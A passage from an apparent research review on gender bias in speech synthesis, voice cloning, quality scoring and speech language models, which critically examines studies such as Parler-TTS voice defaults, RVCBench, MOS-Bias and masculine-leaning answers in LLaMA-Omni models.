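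The scenery sentences have nothing to do with gender, yet Large v1's share of female voices ranged from 37% to 97% across them. A 20-point shift for a single occupation is therefore weak evidence of a stereotype. The shifts for nurses in Mini v0.1 and fishermen in Large v1 are stronger evidence because they fall well outside the range that the scenery sentences produced in the same model.

The share of women in the training data does not explain the models' default voices either. Women supplied about 44% of the training hours for all four models, but without an instruction, two mostly used female voices and two mostly used male ones.

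Kuan and Lee also tried to correct the bias by adding a phrase to the instruction. Adding "Paying attention to diversity" reduced the bias in Large v1 and Mini v1 for many occupations but increased it for others. Two phrases stating more explicitly that people of any gender can do the job often turned a male bias into a female one. Such phrases evidently act as another unpredictable cue and do not make the model balance its choices.

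### A system with little sign of occupational stereotypes

*Who Gets the Mic?* (Puhach, Payberah and Székely, 2025) reports a different result with Bark, a speech synthesis model from Suno that picks a voice based on the text. The researchers gave it 26 short first-person texts, each about a different job, such as "I work as a developer. I argued with the designer", and generated each ten times. They labelled the voices with a classifier and checked its labels by listening.

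Bark can pick up gender from text. It used a female voice for 80% of texts with a female name and a male voice for 89% of texts with a male name. Without names, about 60% of voices were female for both stereotypically female and stereotypically male jobs. For seven jobs, one gender of voice was clearly more common in two separate runs. Four of these followed the stereotype (male voices for mechanics, and female voices for hairdressers, librarians and teachers), and three went against it (female voices for analysts, CEOs and cooks).

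Puhach and colleagues counted a job as having a preference if at least seven of its ten clips had voices of the same gender. If every clip had a 60% chance of a female voice, whatever the job, about ten of the 26 jobs would have passed that threshold for female voices by chance, more than the eight that did. The results for individual jobs are therefore weak evidence, and the comparison between the two groups of jobs is more informative.

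A second test used 60 words that people associate with women or men, in sentences such as "I am a provider". Here Bark did lean towards the stereotype. It used a female voice in 65% of clips for female-associated words and 50% for male-associated ones, a statistically significant difference. Some of the words, such as "housewife" and "guy", are gendered by definition, but "fussy", "prissy" and "seashell" are not, and Bark consistently gave all three a female voice.

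The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Parler-TTS received the job as an instruction about how to sound, while for Bark it was part of what the speaker said. Many of Bark's texts probably also contained a second job with the opposite stereotype, like the designer in the example, which could have cancelled the effect of the first. And ten clips per job can reveal only very strong preferences, compared with Kuan and Lee's 500. Bark may be less biased than Parler-TTS, but this experiment could have missed a moderate bias. (Some speech language models make a similar inference when they listen, judging a speaker's gender from the topic.)

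### Status, career and personality together

Real instructions usually contain more than a job title. In *The Binding Effect*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested combinations of social status, 27 careers and 40 personality words on VoxInstruct, PromptTTS++ and two sizes of Parler-TTS. They generated 100 clips for each instruction and sorted the careers by how often each system gave them a female voice. The table shows the percentage of female voices.

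| Instruction | VoxInstruct | PromptTTS++ | Parler Large | Parler Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High status only | 72 | 0 | 83 | 72 |
| Low status only | 37 | 12 | 25 | 75 |
| High status, female-leaning career | 86 | 40 | 91 | 95 |
| Low status, female-leaning career | 73 | 69 | 62 | 89 |
| High status, male-leaning career | 78 | 20 | 74 | 80 |
| Low status, male-leaning career | 68 | 39 | 29 | 54 |

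In PromptTTS++, a high-status description made a female voice less likely for both kinds of career, but in the other three systems it made a female voice more likely. Chen and colleagues used only one description for each status level, so the effect may depend on the wording.

Adding cues about status and personality to a prompt can reverse a strong association between a job and a gender. PromptTTS++ gave a nurse a female voice in 99% of clips, but it gave a high-status, reckless nurse one in only 17%. A test that used the word "nurse" alone would have missed this reversal.

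To measure how much cues influence each other, Chen and colleagues convert each share of female voices, P, into log-odds:

L = ln(P / (1 − P))

L is zero when P is 50%, positive when most voices are female and negative when most are male. For two cues,

interaction = L(both cues) − [L(first cue alone) + L(second cue alone)]

Parler Large produced female voices 83% of the time with high status alone (log-odds L = 1.59) and 99% of the time with a female-leaning career alone (L = 4.60). Adding the two log-odds gives 6.18, or 99.8% female voices, but the actual figure with both was 91% (L = 2.31), an interaction of about −3.9.

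Chen and colleagues take an interaction of zero to mean that the cues act independently, but that holds only if the system has no default preference. Each cue's log-odds already include that preference, so adding two of them counts it twice. Kuan and Lee found that Parler's large model used a female voice 76% of the time with no instruction, which is a log-odds of 1.14. Correcting for this double counting reduces the interaction from −3.9 to about −2.7. Cues do seem to interact, but some of the reported effects come from the calculation, especially in systems with a strong default preference.

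Chen and colleagues trace much of the bias to the text encoder, the pretrained part that turns the instruction into numbers. Their evidence is good for PromptTTS++, whose encoder, BERT, places female-leaning careers closer to words for women and male-leaning careers closer to words for men. It is poor for Parler-TTS, whose encoder places male-leaning careers closer to words for women than it places female-leaning careers, so bias in the encoder cannot be the whole explanation.

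### Female voices as a default and as a product

Criticism of gendered synthetic voices began with companies' design choices. Early assistants such as Alexa and Siri had female voices by default and personalities that resembled a stereotypical secretary. UNESCO's 2019 report *I'd Blush if I Could*, named after Siri's reply to a sexist insult, urged companies to stop making assistants female by default. In 2021, Apple began asking English-speaking users to choose Siri's voice when they set up a device.

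*Sexualised synthetic personas encode and amplify gendered power asymmetries through voice* (Ross, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) examines ElevenLabs, a large company that sells synthetic voices. In 2025, "seductive" and "sultry" were among the top three categories of emotional voices on its website, and nearly all the voices in them were female. The company has since made these categories less prominent and now offers equal numbers of female and male voices in them.

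Ross and colleagues had 120 listeners in the United States and Canada describe ten of the voices, to find out whether equal numbers also meant equal portrayals. Six voices came from sexualised categories such as "flirty", and four from categories such as "informative". The sexualised voices read both a flirtatious script from the website and a neutral passage about rainbows. After each clip, listeners chose three adjectives from a list of 36.

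Listeners more often described the male voices as dominant and in positive terms, and the female voices as submissive and in sexual terms. With the flirtatious script, 57% of the adjectives for the sexualised female voices were sexual, compared with 46% for the male ones. With the neutral passage, the shares were 36% and 18%. The female voices therefore sounded sexualised even when the words were not. Ross and colleagues suggest this was because of breathiness and sighs. Consistent with this, the company's descriptions of all three sexualised female voices include the word "breathy".

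The sample of voices was small, with three sexualised voices of each gender, and the statistical analysis accounted for differences between listeners but not between voices. The results are good evidence about these popular voices but weaker evidence about the whole catalogue. They also show that a company can offer a balanced range of voices, or let users choose, without removing stereotypes from the voices themselves.

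### How well a system reproduces a voice

*RVCBench* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 freely downloadable voice-cloning systems under difficult conditions, such as background noise and long texts. It also compared results for 22 women and 18 men from VCTK, a set of clean English recordings with various accents.

Three of their measures matter most here. Word error rate checks whether the clone says the right words. Speaker similarity uses a speaker-recognition model, which turns each recording into a list of numbers that represents the voice, and measures how closely two lists point in the same direction:

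similarity = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

where a and b are the lists for the clone and the real voice. A value of 1 means the same direction. Mel-cepstral distortion compares the sounds directly. It describes the shape of the sound spectrum in each short slice of audio with a list of numbers, c for the real recording and c′ for the clone, and then averages this quantity over all slices:

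distortion = (10 / ln 10) × √(2 × sum of (c − c′)²)

Jin and colleagues found that almost all the systems had lower (better) distortion for men than for women, while speaker similarity and word accuracy were about the same for both.

The disadvantage for women may be partly an artifact of the measure. The component frequencies of a high-pitched voice are further apart, which makes the shape of the spectrum harder to estimate. An equally good imitation could therefore have a larger measured distortion. A listening test comparing women's and men's clones would show whether people hear the difference. Jin and colleagues ran only a small pilot with listeners, to check their automatic scores in general.

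Equal similarity scores are evidence of equal cloning quality only if the speaker-recognition model distinguishes women's voices as well as men's. *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (2026) reports that ECAPA-TDNN, a widely used model, misidentified female voice actors 24.5% of the time and male ones 6.3%. Another model, whose training data included many voice actors, had error rates of 2.1% for women and 2.9% for men, so the errors on women's voices were not inevitable. If a model confuses women with each other, a clone that sounds like the wrong woman can still get a high similarity score, which would hide poor cloning of women's voices.

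Professional actors deliberately vary their voices, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary speakers. *VIPBench* (2026), which compares models with listeners' judgements of voice identity, found hardly any gender gap except in Whisper. Whisper's correlation score was 0.12 lower for female speakers than for male speakers, while the difference for every other model was at most 0.014.

### Cloning gender-expansive speakers

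Transgender and non-binary people are rare in speech datasets, so voice-cloning systems may have been trained on few voices like theirs. In *No-Shot Text-to-Speech*, Francis, Netzorg and colleagues (2026) tested six systems on "gender-expansive" speakers, their term for people who identify as other than cisgender. They compared 14 such speakers, from a dataset in which people described their own gender, with 14 speakers of American English from a general dataset. Each system received about ten seconds of a person's speech and then generated 15 sentences in that person's voice.

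Sixteen listeners heard voice clones of eight of these people, four from each group. On each screen, they heard a real recording and one clone from each system, and rated how similar each clone was to the real voice, from 0 to 100.

| System | Gender-expansive speakers | Comparison group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| F5TTS | 74.7 | 67.8 | +6.9 |
| E2TTS | 72.1 | 65.2 | +6.9 |
| CosyVoice2 | 62.6 | 56.1 | +6.5 |
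| Zonos | 46.8 | 50.1 | −3.3 |
| XTTS | 42.9 | 55.0 | −12.2 |
| LinaSpeech | 39.9 | 58.9 | −19.0 |

Three systems cloned gender-expansive speakers better, two cloned them worse, and Zonos had no statistically reliable difference. The three that did better were also the best overall, and the deficits in the two that did worse were larger than any of the advantages.

One possible explanation is that weak systems pull every voice towards a typical one, which reduces similarity more when the real voice is unusual. Francis and colleagues suggest that training data could also explain this. F5TTS and E2TTS learned from spontaneous speech collected from the internet, while XTTS and LinaSpeech learned from datasets that contain speech read aloud, which is less varied. The systems also differ in many other ways, so comparing six of them is not enough to tell which difference matters.

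With only four speakers in each group, the statistical tests make the results look more certain than they should. Each group received 192 ratings per system (16 listeners, four speakers and three screens per speaker), and the published test values are consistent with treating all of them as independent, which, as in some of the recognition tests, ignores how much individual speakers differ. If speakers within a group typically differed by 12 points in how well a system clones them, chance alone would often produce a difference of 8 or 9 points between two groups of four. That is more than the advantage in any of the three better systems, so only LinaSpeech's 19-point deficit would stand out.

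The automatic measures, which covered all 14 speakers in each group, also support LinaSpeech's result. Its clones of gender-expansive speakers had lower similarity scores from three speaker-recognition models than its clones of the comparison group, and a higher word error rate (14.1% against 7.2%).

The comparison has other weaknesses. The two groups came from different datasets, so recording quality may differ. Nobody asked the comparison speakers whether they were cisgender, and a classifier assigned a gender to those who had given none. "Gender-expansive" also combines people whose voices may have little in common, such as trans women, trans men and non-binary people, and four speakers are too few to analyse each group separately.

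Francis and colleagues found only one suitable dataset with several such speakers. They warn that a large public collection could expose the people in it to abuse, including unauthorised cloning of their voices, and argue that transgender and queer communities should help design any new dataset. For people who depend on a speech-generating device, a clone that loses the characteristics of their voice can misrepresent who they are each time they speak.

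### Are the quality scores fair?

The standard measure of quality in speech synthesis is the mean opinion score, the average of listeners' ratings on a scale from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). *MOS-Bias* (Ren, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the listeners' gender affects this score. It used BVCC, a collection of clips from speech synthesis and voice conversion systems. Eight listeners rated each clip, and the nearly 5,000 training clips have about 39,000 ratings from people who gave their gender.

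Men's average rating was 2.99 and women's was 2.89. The difference depended on how good the speech was:

| Average score of the clip | Men's rating minus women's |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.167 |
| 2–3 | 0.124 |
| 3–4 | 0.097 |
| 4–5 | 0.030 |

The gap probably shrinks at the top of the scale partly because 5 is the highest possible rating. Ren and colleagues point out that subtracting a fixed amount from men's ratings could not correct the gap, because the amount would be wrong for most clips. By these figures, an all-male panel would rate a poor system about 0.17 points higher than an all-female panel would, but an excellent one only 0.03 points higher, so the men's scores would place the two systems about 0.14 points closer together.

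Male listeners rated both male and female voices 0.10 points higher than female listeners did, so the difference does not put women's voices at a disadvantage. Both groups preferred the female voices, by about 0.14 points. This may be because the better systems in the collection happened to use female voices more often.

Listening tests are slow and expensive, so developers often use software that predicts the mean opinion score. Ren and colleagues trained a common type of automatic scorer on the averaged ratings, without any information about gender. It predicted men's ratings more accurately (mean squared error 0.372) than women's (0.430), although each training clip had more female listeners on average (4.25) than male ones (3.6).

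They conclude that the averaged scores reflect a male standard, which the scorer learns. The figures support the finding that the scorer predicts women's ratings less well, but not necessarily that explanation. If a scorer matched men's average exactly and missed women's by 0.10 points, that difference would add only 0.01 (0.10²) to its squared error for women, whereas the actual gap was 0.058. Women's ratings were also more spread out, which makes them harder to predict, and a scorer that was too generous overall would miss the stricter group by more.

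They then built a scorer with separate outputs for the overall average, men's ratings and women's ratings, and trained it to reduce the errors of all three together:

total error = error on the average + error on men's ratings + error on women's ratings

This lowered the error to 0.332 for men's ratings and 0.366 for women's, and the error for the overall average fell from 0.290 to 0.239. Women's ratings were still harder to predict, but the gap narrowed.

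Automatic scores can also conflict on which speakers a system serves worse. Francis and colleagues scored the clones in their study with three speaker-recognition models and two quality scorers. The table shows whether gender-expansive speakers' clones scored reliably better or worse than the comparison group's on each, alongside the listeners' judgments.

| System | Listeners (similarity) | ECAPA-TDNN (similarity) | TitaNet-L (similarity) | ReDimNet-M (similarity) | wav2vec 2.0 scorer (quality) | UTMOS (quality) |
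|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F5TTS | Better | Better | No difference | Better | No difference | Worse |
| E2TTS | Better | Better | Better | Better | No difference | Worse |
| CosyVoice2 | Better | Better | No difference | Better | Better | Worse |
| Zonos | No difference | Better | Worse | No difference | No difference | Worse |
| XTTS | Worse | No difference | No difference | Better | No difference | Worse |
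| LinaSpeech | Worse | Worse | Worse | Worse | Better | Worse |

The similarity models matched the listeners' judgments in 11 of 18 cases. The most serious mismatch was for XTTS, where listeners rated the gender-expansive speakers' clones 12 points lower and none of the three models detected the gap. For Zonos, the three models each produced a different result.

The quality scorers are harder to check against the listeners, who rated only similarity. A clone can sound clear and natural and still resemble the wrong person, so the wav2vec 2.0 scorer's favourable result for LinaSpeech does not contradict the listeners' ratings. The two quality scorers do disagree with each other, however. UTMOS scores were lower for gender-expansive speakers' clones in all six systems, but by only 0.04 to 0.10 points, which is no larger than the gap Ren and colleagues found between male and female listeners'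 ratings of mediocre speech.

Francis and colleagues suspect that the automatic scorers were trained on too few queer and transgender voices. That is plausible, but differences in recording quality between the two datasets could also have affected the scores. Either way, a small difference or no difference in automatic scores is poor evidence of whether a system treats one group worse.

### Detecting synthetic speech

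*FairSSD* (Singh Yadav and colleagues, 2024) tests software meant to tell synthetic speech from real speech, though it sometimes appears in discussions of fairness in speech synthesis. In tests on more than 900,000 recordings, most of the six detectors were biased by gender, age and accent. The study gives no evidence about whether synthesis systems produce women's and men's voices equally well.

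Bias in detectors also matters because a false alarm labels a real person's voice as fake. False alarms are likely to become more common as clones improve. Jin and colleagues ran nine detectors on the output of the 18 cloning systems and measured each detector's error rate at the setting where it wrongly flags real speech as often as it misses a clone. The median error rate was below 1% for the easiest system to detect but 41% for Qwen3-TTS, not far from the 50% expected from guessing.

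## Why do speech language models need bias tests of their own?

A speech language model receives a speaker's voice as well as the words, so it may answer a woman and a man differently when they ask the same question. Tests of speech recognisers can't detect this because they only check transcripts, and neither can tests of text-only language models, which receive no voice. Researchers began to publish suitable tests in 2024, most of them multiple choice. In these tests the answers hardly depended on the speaker's voice, but some models tended to give stereotypically masculine answers to women and men alike.

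### From sound to answer

In the older design for voice assistants, a speech recogniser transcribes what the user says and a language model answers the transcript. "Which job would suit me?" has the same transcript whoever asks, so the language model can infer the speaker's gender only from the words.

A speech language model skips the transcript. It has three main parts:

1. The speech encoder does the same job as in a recogniser. Whisper's produces 50 lists of numbers for every second of sound.
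2. The connector, usually a small network, converts those lists into the form in which the language model represents words. It often merges neighbouring lists too, because a second of speech contains only two or three words.
3. The language model processes the converted lists along with any written instruction and produces the answer.

Developers usually take a pretrained encoder and a pretrained language model, then train the connector, and often the language model too, on recordings paired with instructions and suitable answers. Some models, such as LLaMA-Omni, also have a part that speaks the answer.

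Translating "I was born" into Italian requires knowing the speaker's gender, because a woman says "sono nata" and a man says "sono nato". VentureBeat's *new benchmark measures gender bias in speech translation systems* describes a test in which a system that transcribed speech before translating it did worst on sentences that required the speaker's gender, because the transcript didn't contain it. A system that translated directly from the sound could use the voice to choose the right form. The direct system did worst on another group of sentences, perhaps because it had much less training data.

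A system that receives a speaker's voice may still not use the gender cues in it. According to Slator's *How Microsoft Wants to Address Gender Bias in AI Speech Translation*, Microsoft researchers found that speech translation systems favoured masculine forms even when the audio made the speaker's gender evident. This bias often came from the text-translation models that developers had used in training.

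### Why bias could carry over

The argument for separate tests builds on what researchers already knew about recognisers:

1. Speech language models often contain a recogniser's encoder. *Listen and Speak Fairly* (2024) lists the parts of three early models, SALMONN, WavLLM and Qwen-Audio-Chat. All three used Whisper's encoder, two of them together with another one.
2. These encoders retain gender cues, as Attanasio and colleagues' classifiers showed for Whisper.
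3. If an encoder represents one group's speech less clearly, a language model that depends on it may misunderstand that group more often.
4. Because the cues reach the language model, it may also adjust its answer to the speaker's apparent gender, even if it got every word right.

Gaps could plausibly carry over in these ways, but the argument doesn't prove that they do. A language model may repair a garbled word from the context, and training on spoken instructions may change how the connector uses the encoder's output. A model may also receive gender cues and ignore them. *Just ASR + LLM?* (2024) found that speech language models did poorly on questions about spoken dialogue when the answer depended on who was speaking.

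### An audit with synthetic voices

Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, looked for such gaps in closed and downloadable systems. For their audit, TRIAD, Google's Gemini 3.1 speech synthesiser read 120 sentences in 24 voices and ten styles, such as cheerful, angry and whispered. The voices cover every combination of two genders, three age bands and four accents. Every voice reads the same sentences in the same styles, so differences in wording cannot confound the comparison, as they can in most recordings of real people.

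They tested two closed models, OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 and Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live, on 11,520 clips each, covering four of the ten styles.

| | gpt-realtime-2 | gemini-3.1-flash-live |
|---|---|---|
| Style recognised, women's voices | 71.4% | 73.0% |
| Style recognised, men's voices | 65.2% | 67.9% |
| Questions answered correctly, General American accent | 93.8% | 94.6% |
| Questions answered correctly, Mandarin accent | 88.1% | 89.8% |

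Both models recognised the speaking style better in women's voices, by 6.2 and 5.1 percentage points. When Shamsaie and Modarressi shuffled the gender labels among whole voices, a gap that wide almost never appeared. Most emotion recognisers in *Emo-bias* also had slightly higher scores for women. This fits the idea that speech language models inherit gaps from older systems, but both models are closed, so outsiders can't inspect their encoders to check whether the gap comes from there. The question-answering results are broken down by accent and age band but not by gender.

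Shamsaie and Modarressi also measured how far the models' responses shifted when only the voice changed. They converted each response into numbers for its words, pitch, loudness and speed, and compared the distances between responses:

voice effect = shift when only the voice changes / shift when only the sentence changes

They first subtracted the variation that appeared when the synthesiser read the same clip again. A value of 0 would mean that responses depended only on what the speaker said. The values were 0.23 for gpt-realtime-2 and 0.19 for gemini-3.1-flash-live, but they combine the effects of gender, age and accent. They also include changes in how the model speaks, so a model that gave every voice the same words but spoke more slowly to some would score above 0.

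The audit's biggest weakness is that a single synthesiser produced every voice. If it expresses cheerfulness or anger more clearly in its female voices, any system would recognise women's styles better, and the gap would come from the synthesiser. Shamsaie and Modarressi acknowledge this confound and point out that OpenAI's model also had an accent gap, so the results can't just reflect a Google model processing Google voices. That is a fair point, but more expressive female voices would affect both companies' models.

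Their checks against 60 hours of real conversation are more reassuring, because ten encoders ranked in almost the same order on real speech as on the synthetic clips (a rank correlation of 0.93), though the checks covered only encoders that anyone can download. It would also help to know whether people recognise the styles better in the female clips, which should be possible to test because human checkers already labelled 8% of the clips.

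### Voices and words in the same numbers

Shamsaie and Modarressi measured how cleanly the outputs of the ten downloadable encoders separate the 120 sentences and the 24 voices, on a scale from 0 to 1. Whisper's encoder scored 0.86 for sentences and 0.54 for voices, and Qwen2-Audio's scored 0.85 and 0.58. Both therefore keep a good deal of information about the voice, although WavLM, which learned from speech without transcripts, keeps more, with a voice score of 0.84.

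They then asked whether an encoder stores voices and words separately. Sentences differ along some directions in the encoder's space, and voices differ along others. If the two sets of directions are at right angles, a classifier that reads only the words is unaffected by the voice. If they coincide, a change of voice looks like a change of words. Their measure, leakage, averages this over eight pairs of directions:

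leakage = average of cos²(angle between the directions)

It is 0 for right angles and 1 for identical directions. They proved that, on average, a simple classifier responds differently to two groups of speakers by at least an amount that grows with leakage:

average squared difference ≥ ρ² × δ² × leakage / 8

Here δ is the distance between the two groups' voices, and ρ² is the share of the classifier that lies along the word directions. With both set to 1, the formula gives 0.064 for Whisper, which has a leakage of 0.51, and 0.036 for WavLM, which has a leakage of 0.29. The proof covers only linear classifiers, and a language model is far more complicated.

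Leakage explains accent gaps much better than gender gaps. Across the ten encoders, the published figures give a correlation of 0.94 between leakage and the gap between accents in how cleanly sentences separate. The correlation between leakage and the gap between women and men in how cleanly styles separate is −0.43, a value that could easily arise by chance with ten encoders. The four encoders with transcription or language-model training had among the highest leakage but the smallest gender gaps. One reason may be that they retain little information about style, which leaves less room for a gap.

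### ORCA, a repair for encoders

Shamsaie and Modarressi also built a repair called ORCA. Adversarial training tries to delete gender from an encoder's output, whereas ORCA keeps it and stores it apart from the words:

1. A small network takes the encoder's numbers and adds a correction to them. The encoder itself doesn't change.
2. Three outputs specialise in sentences, voices and styles. Training pulls together clips that share a sentence in the first output, a voice in the second and a style in the third, and pushes other clips apart.
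3. A penalty grows as the three outputs use overlapping directions.
4. Every training batch contains equal numbers of clips from all 24 voices.

total error = sentence error + voice error + style error + λ × overlap

| Encoder | Leakage | Gender gap in style | Accent gap in sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| WavLM | 0.29 | 0.036 | 0.041 |
| WavLM with ORCA | 0.08 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| Whisper | 0.51 | 0.031 | 0.089 |
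| Whisper with ORCA | 0.11 | 0.015 | 0.031 |

The gaps in the table were measured on synthetic clips like those used in training, so the results on real recordings are stronger evidence. On CREMA-D, the dataset of acted emotions, the gender gap in recall with WavLM fell from 4.4 to 1.8 points. In a test of transcription across English accents, error rates fell for every group, from 16.1% to 14.9% for the best-served and from 28.7% to 23.5% for the worst-served. FairASR, by contrast, had narrowed relative gaps mostly by raising error rates.

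So far, ORCA has repaired only encoders, and outsiders cannot apply it to gpt-realtime-2 or gemini-3.1-flash-live. A speech language model with a repaired encoder might also need more training, since its connector was trained on the original encoder's outputs. No one has tested whether ORCA would make such a model's answers fairer.

### Are the answers worse for women?

Liu directly tested the quality of Qwen2-Audio's answers on AIR-Bench-Chat, a benchmark of questions about audio clips. The test included 436 recordings of men and 163 of women. Another language model, Llama 3 70B, rated each written answer from 1 to 10 without information about who had spoken.

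The average rating was 6.02 for men's recordings and 6.21 for women's, a ratio of 0.97. The interval was 0.89 to 1.06, so the difference could be chance. After a correction for the wording of the questions, the ratio was 1.00, with an interval of about 0.92 to 1.10, which makes a difference of more than about 10% unlikely. But the benchmark doesn't identify its speakers, so the regression couldn't account for differences between them, and the true uncertainty is probably greater.

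Liu also tested the correction on invented ratings that did not depend on gender, but in which female voices asked most of the hard questions. Men's ratings were 12% higher in a plain comparison, and the correction removed the difference.

A model can stereotype speakers even when its answers to women and men get equal ratings. If it suggests nursing to a woman and surgery to a man, a rater who sees one answer at a time may find both equally helpful.

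### The first tests for stereotypes

*Spoken Stereoset* (2024) was an early attempt to measure whether a user's voice leads a model to stereotype them. A synthetic voice speaks a sentence such as "We were seated at the bar", and the model chooses the best of three continuations. In one, the speaker orders whiskey and talks about politics. In another, the speaker orders Cosmopolitans and talks about fashion. The third is irrelevant. The gender part has 2,847 items in six voices. At least five annotators judged each item, and the researchers dropped items on which fewer than half agreed.

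The bias score is the percentage of stereotyped choices among all stereotyped and anti-stereotyped choices, so 50 means no overall preference. Three speech language models, one of them in two sizes, scored between 48.7 and 52.3 on speech and between 49.6 and 50.9 on transcripts. The paper concludes that the models have little gender bias, probably because their training focused on words.

That conclusion is too generous, because the score pools female and male voices. A model that always chooses whiskey and politics makes the stereotyped choice for every man and the anti-stereotyped choice for every woman. With equal numbers of each, it scores exactly 50, the same as a model with no preference. The models were also weak at the task. With speech as input, they chose one of the two relevant continuations in 60% to 78% of cases, compared with 67% for random guessing. A model that often guesses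 will score near 50 whatever its biases.

*Listen and Speak Fairly* studies stereotypes in what a person says and leaves bias related to the speaker's identity for later work. It compares speech language models with systems that pass a Whisper transcript to a language model. The tasks are translation, working out whom a pronoun refers to, continuing a story and answering questions.

The translation results are the most informative. The models translated English sentences about people in various jobs into languages that mark gender, such as Spanish, where "el CEO" would be wrong for a female CEO. The table compares each speech language model with its underlying language model, which worked from transcripts. The male advantage is the F1 for men in the sentences minus the F1 for women. The stereotype advantage is the F1 for people whose jobs fit gender stereotypes minus the F1 for people whose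 jobs don't.

| Language model | Speech model | Male advantage: transcript | Male advantage: speech | Stereotype advantage: transcript | Stereotype advantage: speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen-Audio | 18.5 | 25.9 | 10.6 | 7.9 |
| Vicuna 7B | SALMONN 7B | 10.5 | 36.4 | 10.4 | 5.3 |
| Vicuna 13B | SALMONN 13B | 10.9 | 24.1 | 14.0 | 10.1 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | WavLLM | 26.0 | 38.4 | 8.2 | 5.0 |

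The speech models relied less on job stereotypes but did much worse on women, and the pattern was similar for German, French and Italian. The male advantage was larger with speech in all 16 comparisons, and the stereotype advantage was smaller in 15. A model that tends to use masculine forms for everyone would produce both results, because its errors depend less on the job. So the drop in stereotyping is not clearly an improvement.

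For question answering, the test used BBQ, an established set of short stories with questions. In the ambiguous version, the story mentions two people but gives no clue which of them the question is about, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. The bias score is

bias = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped answers / answers that pick a person − 1)

Given transcripts, Qwen got 57% of the ambiguous gender questions right, which meant declining to answer. Qwen-Audio got only 2% right because it almost always picked someone. Its bias score was still lower, at 4.2 against 9.3, because its picks were almost random. The score's formula implies that about 52% of them followed the stereotype, compared with about 61% of Qwen's.

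*VoiceBBQ* (2025) extends the text benchmark BBQ to bias related to the speaker's voice. It converts every BBQ story into speech under controlled voice conditions and separates bias caused by the content from bias caused by the sound. It uses the same kinds of score as the text version, so researchers can compare the results. The paper tested LLaMA-Omni and Qwen2-Audio.

### A masculine default

Choi, Seol and colleagues (2025), in *Acoustic-Based Gender Differentiation in Speech-Aware Language Models*, removed the main obstacle in the earlier tests by having female and male voices ask exactly the same questions. Four synthetic female voices and four male ones each asked 1,151 questions, which makes 9,208 recordings. The answer options were in writing, and the questions fell into three categories:

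- Gender-independent questions (402), such as a request for a travel destination, with nature and city life as the options. The speaker's gender should make no difference.
- Gender-stereotyped questions (449), adapted from *Spoken Stereoset*. The speaker mentions a new neighbour, for instance, and the options are planning a barbecue or talking about home decor and recipes.
- Gender-dependent questions (300), such as "What are my primary gonads?", with testes and ovaries as the options. Others concern forms of address or sports rules.

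They tested six models from the LLaMA-Omni family, which differ in size and underlying language model but all use Whisper's encoder. They first measured how far the answers to female and male voices overlapped:

overlap = sum of the smaller counts / sum of the larger counts

Suppose all four male voices get answer A, while three female voices get A and one gets B. The smaller counts for A and B are 3 and 0, and the larger counts are 4 and 1, so the overlap is 3/5 = 0.6. If both groups get the same answers, the overlap is 1. The averages were mostly above 0.9, ranging from 0.91 to 0.95 on gender-independent questions, 0.87 to 0.97 on stereotyped ones and 0.83 to 0.94 on gender-dependent ones.

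Some of the remaining difference probably has nothing to do with gender, since two groups of male voices would not always get identical answers either. The gender-independent questions are a rough baseline for this. Only the oldest model, LLaMA-Omni 8B, had clearly lower overlap on stereotyped questions than on gender-independent ones (0.87 against 0.94), so it may react slightly to the voice.

The second measure, masculine lean, is the share of masculine options a model chose minus the share of feminine ones. A lean of 0.62 means 81% masculine and 19% feminine. The table gives the figures for stereotyped questions, with an asterisk where the lean is statistically reliable. The last column gives the results for the underlying language model, which received the same questions as text.

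| Model | Overlap | Lean, speech | Lean, speech, with "cannot be determined" as an option | Lean, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Omni 8B | 0.87 | 0.38* | −0.32* | 0.02 |
| LLaMA-Omni2 0.5B | 0.96 | 0.62* | 0.21* | −0.29* |
| LLaMA-Omni2 1.5B | 0.94 | 0.24* | 0.24* | 0.41* |
| LLaMA-Omni2 3B | 0.93 | 0.04 | −0.08 | −0.22* |
| LLaMA-Omni2 7B | 0.95 | 0.22* | 0.09 | 0.11* |
| LLaMA-Omni2 14B | 0.97 | 0.17* | 0.03 | −0.15* |

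Five of the six models leaned masculine on stereotyped questions. The sixth, the 3B model, chose masculine options 52% of the time, which is consistent with chance (p = 0.43). Choi and colleagues nevertheless write that all the models leaned masculine.

High overlap with a masculine lean means that these models treat women and men alike, by giving both the answer that fits the male stereotype. A test that only compared answers to female and male voices would give the 0.5B model a nearly perfect score, although it predicted that four speakers in five would prefer the barbecue. A test that only measured lean could miss unequal treatment. The paper's formula takes the masculine share from male voices and the feminine share from female ones, so a model that gave every man the masculine option and every woman the feminine one would have a lean of 0. Tests therefore need to measure both overlap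 and lean.

To check whether the lean toward masculine answers depended on the speaker, Choi and colleagues converted the recordings to gender-neutral voices, which two gender classifiers could no longer reliably tell apart. The lean hardly changed, going from 0.38 to 0.37 for LLaMA-Omni 8B and from 0.62 to 0.64 for the 0.5B model. The models evidently default to masculine answers whatever the voice sounds like.

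Choi and colleagues consider it a failure that the models also gave women and men similar answers to the gender-dependent questions. That is debatable, because a voice doesn't reveal a person's gonads or chromosomes, and a model that relied on it would give many transgender people a wrong answer. When "cannot be determined" was an option, the 14B model chose it for 63% of these questions, and that seems the best available answer to the biological ones.

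### Is the speech encoder to blame?

Choi and colleagues trace the masculine lean mainly to Whisper. They reason that the underlying language models lean in different directions when given text, while nearly all the speech versions lean masculine. The speech versions share Whisper's encoder, so it probably pushes them that way.

The comparison doesn't isolate the encoder's effect, because the speech models also share a connector design and the same developers trained them all to answer spoken questions. Going from the text model to a speech model therefore changes the encoder, the connector and the language model's training at once. Typing the questions into the finished speech models, as *Spoken Stereoset* did with the models it tested, would show how much of the bias comes from the training.

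A fixed bias in the encoder can't explain the lean either, because the lean changes with the answer options. When Choi and colleagues added "cannot be determined" as an option, LLaMA-Omni 8B went from a strong masculine lean to a strong feminine one, although it chose the new option only 10% of the time. The encoder's output for each recording was the same in both tests. Only the 0.5B and 1.5B models still leaned masculine with the new option.

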